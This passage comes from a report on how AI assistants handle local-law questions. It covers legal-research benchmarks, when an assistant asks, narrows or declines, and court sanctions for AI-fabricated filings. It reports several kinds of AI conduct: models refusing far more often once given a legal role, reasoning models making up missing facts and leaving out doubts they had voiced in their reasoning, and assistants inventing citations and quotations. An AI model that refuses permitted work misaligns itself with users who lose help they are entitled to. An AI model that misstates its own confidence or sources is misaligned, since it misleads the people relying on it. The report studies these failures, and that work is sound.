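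Testers should record one of three outcomes for each state: the assistant found a rule, it cited a source showing that there is no such rule, or it found nothing. Only the second outcome supports the conclusion that the state has no such rule. The test should include some states where the rule exists only in a regulation or a court decision, because a search of statutes will miss it. Asking the same question in a 50-state survey and then one state at a time takes little extra work and shows how much the answers depend on the format.

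### How the products compare with lawyers

Searching many states' laws is hard for lawyers too. In October 2025, Vals AI published a comparison of legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers from a US firm. Large law firms supplied 200 questions and reference answers. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. Graders scored each answer for accuracy (50%), sources (40%) and presentation (10%) without knowing who had written it.

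The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Part of the difference may come from answer length. The lawyers wrote less and sometimes left out details that the model answers included, so they lost points on answers that were otherwise correct.

Scores were about 14 points lower on questions about more than one jurisdiction, except for ChatGPT's, which did not drop. There were only 14 such questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The only 50-state question asked which states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer was Colorado, Maryland and New York, with a note that Colorado's repeal of its program would take effect on July 1, 2025. Vals AI collected the responses that month. None of the legal products mentioned Colorado. ChatGPT correctly answered that two states had such laws in force, but it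 cited an article instead of the statutes. The lawyers scored 55%.

For someone testing local rules, the study's main weakness is that each question told the assistant where to search, for example "Search California primary law", so the products did not have to work out which state's law applied. One question named the wrong jurisdiction by accident. The lawyers and three of the four AI products identified the error and answered under the right law. Vals AI discarded the question, but a tester could include a few like it on purpose.

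The choice of products may also have affected the results. Westlaw and Lexis were not among them, and vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vals AI says at least one participant is its customer.

### What newer tests add

Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis seems to have replied publicly to the March 2026 results, and there appears to be no published retest of their current products on the same questions, so the 58% and 64% may be out of date. LaborBench is public, so a buyer can take a few of its question types, look up the current law in a dozen states, and test the version for sale on those questions.

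The most recent results come from general models with web search. *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (EconoTimes, November 2026) describes how Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on 252 invented situations in six states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the models could ask follow-up questions. Another AI system graded the conversations against criteria written by legal experts.

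The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for referring the person to a specific local service, such as a legal aid office or a court's self-help center. Most models gave a national directory instead. The best model, Qwen 3.8 Max, met 76% of the criteria overall, below the 80% that Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact. Finding the right office is a different task from finding the right statute, but both depend on local information that may appear on only a few web pages. Even the best current models, which could search the whole web, often failed to find this information or did not pass it on.

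## When the assistant should ask, narrow its answer or decline

Even good search tools miss local rules, so an assistant will often have only part of what it needs to answer. It can ask for a missing fact, give a narrower answer, or direct the user to the official rule without saying what the rule is. These options are better than guessing or refusing, and which one is best depends on what is missing.

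### Four responses to the deposit question

An assistant should ask a question when a missing fact would change the answer. For a question about a deposit, that fact is usually the state. It should give an answer limited to one jurisdiction when it knows which jurisdiction's law applies and has the current text of the rule. If it knows which law applies but can't confirm what that law now says, it should point to the official source and leave out any specific figure. It should decline when it has no source that settles the question.

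In the examples below, RCW stands for the Revised Code of Washington.

| Response | Situation | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | A tenant asks how long her landlord has to return her deposit, but doesn't say where she lives | "Which city and state is the apartment in, and what day did you move out? The deadline depends on the state." | "Could you tell me more about your situation?" |
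| Scoped answer | The apartment is in Seattle, and the assistant has opened the current statute | "30 days after your lease ended and you moved out. That is Washington's rule for private rentals, in RCW 59.18.280 as of today. I haven't checked Seattle's ordinances." | "Usually about 30 days, but laws vary and this isn't legal advice." |
| Point to the source | The apartment is in Seattle, but the search failed | "RCW 59.18.280 sets the deadline. I couldn't open the current version, so please read it on the state legislature's website before you write to your landlord." | "It's 21 days, but check the official website to be sure." |
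| Decline | The Seattle landlord is late and blames a flood | "I can't tell you whether the flood excuses the delay. The statute makes an exception for events beyond the landlord's control, but I found no court decision on a case like yours. Without an excuse, the limit is 30 days." | "I'm an AI and can't give legal advice. Please consult a lawyer." |

Asking the tenant "Could you tell me more?" may get a long story about the lease that never mentions the state. The bad scoped answer happens to have the right number, but the tenant can't tell which jurisdiction's law it comes from or how old it is. The reply that says "21 days" gives Washington's former deadline, and a tenant who has been given a number has less reason to check. The bad refusal gives no answer at all, though only the effect of the flood is uncertain.

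In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose grading each reply on whether it should have answered, narrowed the answer, asked, warned, abstained or corrected a false assumption. More than one of these can apply to the same reply. On high-risk questions, a reply gets no credit for this part of the grade if it presents an unsupported deadline as settled law. Credit is capped if the reply asks a useful question but also overclaims, or if it refuses entirely when it could have given a narrower answer.

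They tried out the scheme on six questions, with three replies to each that they wrote themselves, so the exercise does not show how often real assistants fail. But it does show a problem with counting only false statements. All six blanket refusals passed the checks on whether the law supported their claims, because they contained almost none, and failed only on whether the response suited the question.

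One pair of questions also tests for too much caution. A person who has lost a federal civil case asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The answer is yes if the opponent was a private company, so refusing to answer would be too cautious. If the opponent was the Department of Veterans Affairs, the person has 60 days, because a different part of the same rule covers federal agencies.

### How software can detect a doubtful answer

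Software can check fairly easily whether a question names a place. Detecting that an answer may be wrong is harder.

One approach is to have the model state its confidence and withhold any answer below a threshold, as under the threshold scoring rule used in a test. This works only if the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on local rules, and it may well be overconfident there. A model can also leave out doubts it could express. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, can detect internally whether it is solvable but often don't report when it isn't.

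Software can measure how often repeated answers to the same question agree. Curran and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and found a rank correlation of −0.89 between agreement and the hallucination rate. For major hallucinations alone, the correlation was −0.94. A value of −1 would mean that the rate always fell as agreement rose.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works on a single answer. They appear to compare ten groups, one for each level of agreement, rather than 900 separate answers. The paper marks the correlation for GPT-4o alone, −0.60, as only weakly significant, but it would be far beyond chance if it compared 300 separate answers. A correlation between groups shows that the error rate falls as agreement rises. It doesn't show how often the assistant is wrong when all ten answers agree, which a buyer needs to know.

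Word-for-word matching is too strict for a deposit question, because "21 days" and "three weeks" are the same answer. Comparing the number of days and the statute cited would make more sense.

This check can fail when a model consistently gives the majority rule, as GPT-4.1's identical errors in the car accident case suggest. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering "21 days" each time it is asked about Seattle. In ten answers, there is about a 91% chance that at least nine will be "21 days", and the software will then treat that answer as reliable. If the model were equally likely to answer 21 or 30 days, the chance of ten identical answers would be only 0.2%. Neither probability depends on which number is correct.

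There appears to be no published measurement of how often this happens with minority rules. A tester can measure it by asking each question in a set of paired questions ten times and reporting how often unanimous answers are wrong, separately for common and minority rules.

Another check compares the assistant's answer with the majority rule. If the two match, the software treats the answer as unconfirmed until it finds supporting text. This catches the errors that sampling is likely to miss, but it also flags many correct answers. If 30 of 50 states follow the majority rule and the assistant states that rule for every state, the check will flag all 50 answers, including the 30 correct ones. It can also miss errors. If the majority rule is 30 days, the check would flag the correct answer for Seattle, also 30 days, but not the outdated "21 days". A match therefore justifies looking up the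 statute more than it justifies declining to answer.

The most useful check is whether the retrieved text supports the answer. Software has to compare the jurisdiction, date and type of case as well as the number. In the Veterans Affairs case, the wrong answer would pass a check of the number alone, because the 30-day appeal rule does contain "30 days".

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained reward models to judge whether an assistant should answer or decline. A reward model scores other models' answers, and developers can use the scores in training. The researchers took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and gave models ten passages with each. In half of the versions, they removed the passage with the answer. They then taught the reward models to prefer a correct, supported answer when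 the passages were sufficient and a reply that declined when they were insufficient.

The best combination of training data improved the reward models' ability to pick the better reply by up to 25.6 percentage points. Training mainly on Victorian criminal law also improved results by 16.2 points on questions about US housing statutes, so some of the skill carries over between legal systems. But when the researchers made a question unanswerable, they also removed the other passages on the same topic. An assistant that retrieves California's deposit statute for a tenant in Seattle has a passage on the right topic from the wrong state, which is probably harder to reject than the passages left in the study.

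### Whether models ask for missing facts

People with legal problems often leave out important facts. *PLawBench* (2026) includes consultations in which the client is vague, omits critical information or hides something unfavorable, and the model must ask follow-up questions to get the facts.

*LexPilot* (2026), a test built on Chinese civil cases, shows why testers should measure the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. Under the original instructions, models could predict a verdict without asking for clarification. The researchers therefore told the models to ask, gave them up to two rounds, and counted a consultation as successful if at least one question was both relevant and answerable from the facts of the case. LegalOne-8B, a small legal model, did worse than most general models on this measure, although it was relatively good at detecting that information was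 missing, so an assistant may detect that the tenant's question is incomplete and still not ask a useful question.

The best evidence on how assistants respond when the user names no jurisdiction comes from *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*. The researchers gave seven models 60 short topics, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", without naming a country. Given English prompts with no added instructions, the four US-developed models assumed a single country in about 30% of replies, nearly always the United States. They discussed several countries in 35% and stayed general in the remaining 35%. The study did not separately count replies that asked which country the user meant, and real users usually write fuller questions than these.

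Telling the models to be helpful, direct and concise barely changed how often the US-developed models assumed one country. But telling all seven models to give only one answer had a large effect, and 74.5% of their replies to English prompts then used US law. A vendor that wants short, decisive replies could remove much of a model's caution with such an instruction, so a buyer should test the finished product and not just the underlying model.

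The problem extends beyond law. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on 575 ambiguous questions and 425 unambiguous ones, and found that they can recognize ambiguity but rarely ask the user to resolve it.

### The effect of reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models withhold an answer when they should. Its 20 sets of questions included more than 35,000 that had no proper answer. Some of these rested on a false premise or concerned events after the model's training. Others lacked a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when someone asks how much of a drug to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. A deposit question that doesn't name a state is incomplete in the same way.

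The researchers counted any reply that avoided a definite answer as abstention, including replies that asked a question or answered only in part. No model did well on every set of questions. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set with no known answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger versions of Meta's Llama model did hardly better than small ones.

Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. When a math problem lacked a number, the reasoning models often made one up. Giving one of them more time to reason raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes reduced it. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. The researchers suspect that training rewarded definite answers.

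The 24% figure comes from two open models from early 2025, so it should not be applied to reasoning models in general. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Instructions describing when to hold back were a partial remedy. They increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, without many more refusals of answerable questions.

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, use these findings to argue that better legal reasoning could make AI less safe for self-represented litigants. People without a lawyer may leave out relevant facts that a lawyer would supply, and a model trained to reach definite answers may fill them in itself. This concern is reasonable, but newer work suggests the problem lies in what training rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that rewarding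 more economical reasoning helps with incomplete questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a model to decline and then explain what was missing or wrong, which would help a tenant much more than a bare refusal.

### What current models do when they don't know

Newer models can be much better at declining questions beyond their knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Its 6,000 factual questions cover six subjects, including law. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, reported that the lowest hallucination rate of any model was 26%. Two Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4% on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

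"Hallucination rate" here means the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. The next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably declines most questions.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the other 9% or so. When it did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time (12 out of 21). The model may therefore suit a law firm that checks every answer better than a public service for tenants.

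A newer version of a model isn't always more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that when the models answered factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. A buyer who has measured an assistant's coverage and errors should measure them again when the vendor changes the model.

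The same report says that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But a model that answers questions about evictions may still fail to detect when its answer is wrong. These factual tests also use complete questions, so a good score does not show that a model will ask where the tenant lives when the user leaves that out.

### The case against declining often

If an assistant adds a general disclaimer such as "laws vary, so consult a lawyer" to every reply, the tenant cannot tell which answers need checking. The tenant will probably learn to ignore the warning.

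Refusing to answer prevents some errors but also withholds correct answers. Suppose an assistant would be right about a small state's deposit law 80% of the time. If it declined every question, it would spare one tenant in five a wrong answer but deny the other four a right one. Some tenants would turn to an outdated web page or a less careful chatbot instead. The refusals would also mostly affect people in places about which little has been written, who already get the worst answers from the models.

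Some refusals have nothing to do with uncertainty. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models of the kind that a court or lawyer might run on their own computer for privacy. In criminal matters, giving a model a legal role raised its refusal rate by a factor of 2 to 20. This was a larger increase than that caused by a jailbreak prompt, a manipulative request that developers often train models to resist. Most people setting up a legal assistant would probably start by instructing the model to act as one.

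The argument is strongest for self-represented litigants, because they may be unable to follow the advice to "consult a lawyer". Lou and Shin cite estimates that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) cites a finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, that low-income Americans get no help or too little with 92% of their civil legal problems. It also describes "advice deserts" in England and Wales, areas where no office offers legal aid. If an assistant withholds an imperfect answer, someone in that position may not get one elsewhere.

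But frequent requests for clarification are an extra burden for immigrants and international students who don't yet know the local terms, as *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* notes. Users may give up if an assistant asks many questions before saying anything useful.

But the people with the fewest alternatives are also the least able to catch a mistake. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that self-represented litigants are the most likely to rely on AI for drafting and the least likely to have access to commercial legal databases. The harm from a mistake also depends on the question. A tenant may annoy her landlord if she demands her deposit a week early, but she may lose her case if she appeals a week late. An assistant should therefore be more willing to answer a question about when to demand a deposit than one about when an appeal is due.

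### What a scoped answer keeps

A scoped answer avoids much of this conflict because it gives the tenant the number but limits it to what the assistant has checked. Taranukhin and Shwartz call the goal "calibrated assistance instead of maximal refusal". They suggest that a public service could explain the general steps for filing a claim and withhold only the deadline until it knows the jurisdiction and the event from which the deadline is counted.

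Stating the jurisdiction also lets people without legal training notice when an answer gives another place's rule. A tenant in Seattle can't tell that "21 days" is wrong, but if the reply begins "In California, 21 days", she can see that it doesn't apply to her. The jurisdiction should therefore come first, where a hurried reader will see it. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* recommends the same placement whenever a model has to assume a country.

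Pointing to the official source also keeps some of the value, especially for statutes, which state legislatures generally publish online for free. A tenant given the citation "RCW 59.18.280" can go straight to that section instead of searching the whole code, as "check your state's law" would require. The pointer is less useful when the answer depends on court decisions, which are harder to find and interpret without a lawyer.

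Naming a jurisdiction makes a wrong answer more convincing. If interference leads the model to write "In Washington, 21 days", the tenant has no reason to doubt it. An assistant should name a jurisdiction and a date only when it has the text of the rule in front of it and has checked that the text comes from that place. When it has only its memory, it should leave out the number of days and give the tenant the section number if it can confirm it, or the name of the official code if it can't.

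## What sanctions for AI-fabricated filings show

When someone files an AI assistant's answer in court without checking it, a judge or an opponent may find a mistake in it. Courts around the world have published more than 2,000 decisions about such filings. These decisions are good evidence of which mistakes people catch and how judges respond, but much weaker evidence of how often assistants get the law wrong, especially local law.

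The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023, as Hicks recounts, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Castel attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis loaded the text of the fake case into their databases and turned its citations into links. Both companies fixed the problem within days.

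### What the main database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of decisions about AI hallucinations. He normally adds a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. He makes exceptions for some cases in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. In one Missouri case on the list, the court later accepted evidence that a person had made the errors without AI.

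*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026. It gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

The last figure covers only 54 of the quarter's 92 days. At the third quarter's pace, the count for those 54 days would have been about 221, roughly twice the actual figure. Some of the gap may be due to the delay between a court's decision and its appearance in the database. Charlotin relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, so the newest decisions are the most likely to be missing. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's US entries on a Thursday in October 2025, and by the following Monday Charlotin had added three cases and updated two others. *100 UK AI Hallucination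 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) added thirteen decisions at once to a separate British list in October 2026, bringing the total to 100.

The quarterly figures are also hard to reconcile with the total. They add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases for all the years before 2026. But the database already contained 912 in mid-November 2025, when it listed 50 decisions from a 15-day period, so it should have passed 1,000 by the end of that year. Perhaps the quarterly figures group decisions by when Charlotin recorded them, and he recorded many late-2025 decisions in early 2026. In that case, the first quarter's count is too high and the decline looks steeper than it was.

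Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Hicks counts more than 800 cases involving lawyers among about 2,000 worldwide. UNC Law Library reports 1,058 cases in the United States by early June 2026, about 60% involving self-represented litigants and about 40% involving lawyers. Lee classifies 64% of his British entries as people or companies representing themselves and 18% as lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. These figures don't show which group makes mistakes more often, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group submits.

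The same caution applies to comparisons between law firms. Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. But she notes that small practices also dominate the American legal profession. The AI tool is known in only 34 of the cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six and Lexis's in three. These counts show that legal research products have contributed to bad filings, but not whether they are safer or riskier than ChatGPT.

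Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented US cases of AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Clio sells software to law firms, so it has an interest in a low figure. The rate is also a poor measure of the risk of using AI, since many of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI and no legal brief.

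### What the sanctioned filings got wrong

In November 2025, a lawyer before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal cited a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". The tribunal found that no such statute exists, declined to consider the fraud claims based on it, and imposed no penalty. Charlotin lists the use of AI as implied. The province does have a Fraudulent Conveyance Act, so a model may have garbled a real name. The mistake was easy to confirm because anyone can look up the title of a provincial statute. A wrong deadline attributed to a real statute would have been harder to notice.

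In two federal cases from 2026, lawyers described real authorities falsely. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer was appealing a client's drug sentence to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. He had a staff member upload documents from the case to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product, which drafted the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. Every authority in the brief existed, but three of the quotations did not. The brief also said that the court had reversed an increase in another defendant's sentence, when the court had upheld the increase.

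The file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made the judges suspicious, and they found the bad citations when they reviewed the brief. They held that lawyers must verify every citation whatever tool they use, even one from a trusted legal publisher. The fact that the authorities were real did not excuse the lawyer. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the officials who could discipline him. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

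In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina publicly reprimanded a former government lawyer. He had used an AI tool, which the order does not name, to draft a brief in a dispute over a military health program's coverage of a medicine. The plaintiff noticed that the brief contained invented quotations and misstated what courts had decided. The brief cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295.

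The lawyer first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. At a later hearing, he admitted that he had used AI and said he had panicked on December 22 after accidentally saving another document over his draft. The judge rejected this explanation, relying in part on a local rule that allows 21 days to respond to that kind of motion. The lawyer had until December 30 but filed the brief on December 23.

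The judge also found that the brief's legal arguments were valid, even though the quotations supporting them were not. He therefore relied on the court's general power to punish abuse of its process, rather than on the federal rule against arguments with no basis in law. So sanctions may not show whether an assistant stated the law correctly. A tenant's lawyer in Seattle could face sanctions for stating Washington's 30-day deposit rule correctly but supporting it with an invented quotation. A lawyer who applied California's 21-day rule instead, and quoted the California statute accurately, would probably just lose the argument.

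### Local counsel and the size of the penalty

Lawyers from another state usually work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practice before the court. Local counsel should be able to catch an assistant's or out-of-state colleague's mistakes about local law, but only if they have time to read the filing. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules through a brief with AI-generated authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. Local counsel, whom the judge did not fine, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

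Other judges have been stricter. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) sanctioned five of the six lawyers in a case, including the Kansas local counsel, in proportion to their roles, and released the sixth from further sanctions. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania imposed the sanction for eight fake citations, which came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". The judge also ordered both the lawyer and local counsel to send the ruling to interested parties. In what appears to be the same case, local counsel had sworn to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania that he would remain responsible for his New York colleague's filings. A lawyer who accepts that role should insist on receiving the draft early enough to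 check it.

In the harshest recent penalty, which had many causes, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on November 24, 2026. She had cited four nonexistent cases in a lawsuit against the city. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), the federal judge in the lawsuit asked her for copies of the four cases, and she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. She did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her at a hearing. The judge fined her $7,500 and found that she had also misrepresented seven other cases.

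The lawyer's suspension does not show the usual penalty for four fake citations, because the disciplinary complaint covered five client matters. She also owed more than $647,000 in judgments, most of it to a couple who had won a malpractice case against her for mishandling their dispute with a roofing company. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, she had not paid any of the court-ordered penalties.

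Fines are often much smaller. The North Carolina court mentions fines of $5,000 in *Mata*, $6,000 in a New Jersey case, and $1,000 to $3,000 each for three lawyers in Wyoming. Honesty often matters more than the number of errors. The same opinion describes a public defender who reported the fake cases in her own filing and was allowed to correct it. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes another case, in which the majority of a federal appeals panel responded to false citations and quotations with a reminder to be careful, while a dissenting judge would have imposed sanctions. A buyer therefore can't use the size of a fine to estimate how badly an assistant performed.

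### Errors that leave no record

A mistake enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, a court addresses it in a decision, and someone finds that decision. Mistakes are easiest to notice when people can look them up. The 50 entries dated November 4 to 18, 2025, show how this affects which mistakes are recorded. Charlotin labels each entry by the kind of error, and many have more than one label.

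| Kind of error | Entries, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Something fabricated, usually a case | 41 |
| A real source misrepresented | 21 |
| A false quotation | 16 |
| A repealed law or overturned case | 2 |
| Law from the wrong jurisdiction | None labeled this way |

The two entries with outdated law also contained fabricated cases. In one, from Colorado, the filing had four fabricated cases, four misrepresented ones and one repealed law, and the court ordered $28,000 in fines and costs. Someone probably checked the whole filing after finding a fake case. If the repealed law had been the only mistake, it might have gone unnoticed.

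The category is missing partly because Charlotin could label a decision from the wrong state as misrepresented. But courts also have less reason to write about this kind of mistake. Lawyers often have good reason to cite decisions from other states, for example when their own state's courts have not considered a question. Suppose a tenant in Seattle sues over a late deposit and cites California's 21-day limit. The landlord's lawyer would reply that Washington allows 30 days, and the judge would apply Washington's rule. The decision might never mention AI, because the tenant could have made the same mistake with a search engine.

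Omissions in a filing are harder to notice than fabrications, because they leave no false statement that anyone could look up. A lawyer who relies on an assistant's answer about state law may never learn that the city adds a duty to pay interest on deposits. If the other side doesn't know either, no one makes the claim.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson sort the errors discussed in real court filings into five types: nonexistent cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, false quotations and misrepresented content. None of these types covers an accurately described case from the wrong state.

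The researchers put these types of errors into excerpts from real briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them with search tools. It caught every nonexistent case and 84% of the misrepresented ones, but only 18% of the wrong page numbers, mainly because free databases often omit the official page numbers. Detection therefore depends heavily on having the right source to compare with, and opponents and judges may lack ready access to that source for many city ordinances and standing orders.

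Some filings also face less scrutiny. In a Connecticut case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer cited three fabricated cases against a self-represented opponent. The judge imposed a $500 sanction and wrote that this opponent could not have been expected to alert the court, which had to investigate the citations itself. Judges have limited time for this. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a federal judge in Texas who said her busy court had "scant resources" to look for erroneous AI citations.

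State courts, where most deposit disputes belong, are also underrepresented. UNC Law Library counts about 720 federal and 340 state cases in the US entries, although Americans file the vast majority of their lawsuits in state courts. Federal courts keep their records in one place, so their decisions are easier to find. A wrong answer that a tenant follows without going to court leaves no record.

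A complete audit of court filings would reveal more than sanctions do, as one has in science. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that at least 146,932 references from 2025 did not exist. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of these errors. Courts may catch a larger share, because an opponent has a reason to check a brief, but there appears to be no comparable audit of court filings. Such an audit would also need to check whether each real authority applied in that court, which Yin's method could not show.

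### Local mistakes that someone did catch

Clear examples of a missed local requirement are rare. The *AI sanction cases archive* (2025), a blog that summarizes court decisions, describes a self-represented plaintiff who used AI to prepare a brief and did not disclose it, although a local rule required him to. The defendant pointed this out, but the court imposed no sanction because the plaintiff had no lawyer and had received no earlier warning. It said it might impose one next time.

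This example is unusual because the rule was about AI itself, so an opponent who suspected AI use had an obvious reason to look for it. If an assistant overlooked a more ordinary rule, such as a limit on the length of briefs or a deadline for exhibits, the clerk might reject the filing or the judge might ignore the exhibit without anyone asking how the mistake happened.

Lawyers do recognize the risk. At a technology conference covered by the ABA Journal, a speaker warned that an assistant might cite federal law where state law governs, or provide case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso, two Texas cities with different state appeals courts. These are warnings, not sanctioned cases, but they describe the mistakes that paired questions in a local-law test can detect.

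### Whether the problem is shrinking

Charlotin does not consider hallucinations a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He attributes most of the decline in 2026 to better models and tools, and calls hallucination mostly a technical issue. Tests of current models give this explanation some support. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, cited thousands of sections of Thai law from memory without inventing one.

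But the newest models can't explain much of the decline so far, because courts take months to respond to a bad filing. The brief in the North Carolina case dates from December 2025, and the judge issued his order in May 2026. The Delaware judge ruled in November 2026 on a brief from the year before. Many of the database's 2026 decisions must concern documents that people wrote with 2025 models. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may have stopped writing about every fake citation now that the problem is familiar.

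Liu and colleagues question whether the tools most people use have improved as steadily as the best ones. They gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's free models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than the best earlier versions. At that rate, a document with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation if the errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would make that figure too high.

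GPT-5.1 is now a year old, so the study can't show whether today's free models are better. It does show why improvements in the most capable models may be slow to reach self-represented litigants, who make up most of the database and often depend on free tools. The newer models in the study also cited more cases per document, including less familiar ones that take longer to check.

Lee knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. His list now has 100 entries, and he says he was wrong. The list shows that fake citations have continued to reach British courts, but not that the error rate has risen, because it includes suspected and disputed cases and has grown partly through better searching.

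A different objection to Charlotin's view is that subtler errors are replacing fake cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that said in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. The Sixth Circuit and North Carolina cases both fit this description. So does a case in Delaware's Chancery Court, where a judge fined a lawyer at a large firm $2,500 (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*). *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes what appears to be the same case, in which the lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI. After he learned that his quotations did not exist, his corrected version dropped the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly.

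Hicks cites research by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The models also conceded points that the client did not need to give up, and an opponent would have little reason to complain about that.

The decline in recorded cases is compatible with both views. Suppose courts catch and report half of the filings that cite an invented case, but only 5% of the filings that apply the wrong state's law. In the first year, people submit 1,000 filings of each kind, and 550 enter the database. In the second year, better tools reduce the filings with invented cases to 500, but 1,500 now apply the wrong state's law. Only 325 enter the database, a fall of 41%, although there are still 2,000 bad filings.

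These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that wrong-jurisdiction errors are increasing. Researchers could use Charlotin's labels to partly test whether subtler errors are replacing fake cases. Of the 50 entries from November 2025, nine involved no fabrication, only false quotations or misrepresented sources. If subtler errors are taking over, that share should be higher among decisions from late 2026. To measure errors about local law, researchers would have to draw a random sample of state court filings and have lawyers who practice in those courts check whether each cited rule applies.

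## What lawyers must check to meet their duty of competence

A lawyer who relies on an AI assistant's answer is as responsible for it as if a junior colleague had supplied it. The duty of competence requires a lawyer to bring the knowledge and preparation a matter needs. Regulators have mostly applied this existing duty to AI without creating new ones. How much a lawyer has to check depends on the task and the jurisdiction, as states and courts have adopted different rules about AI.

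### The American conduct rules

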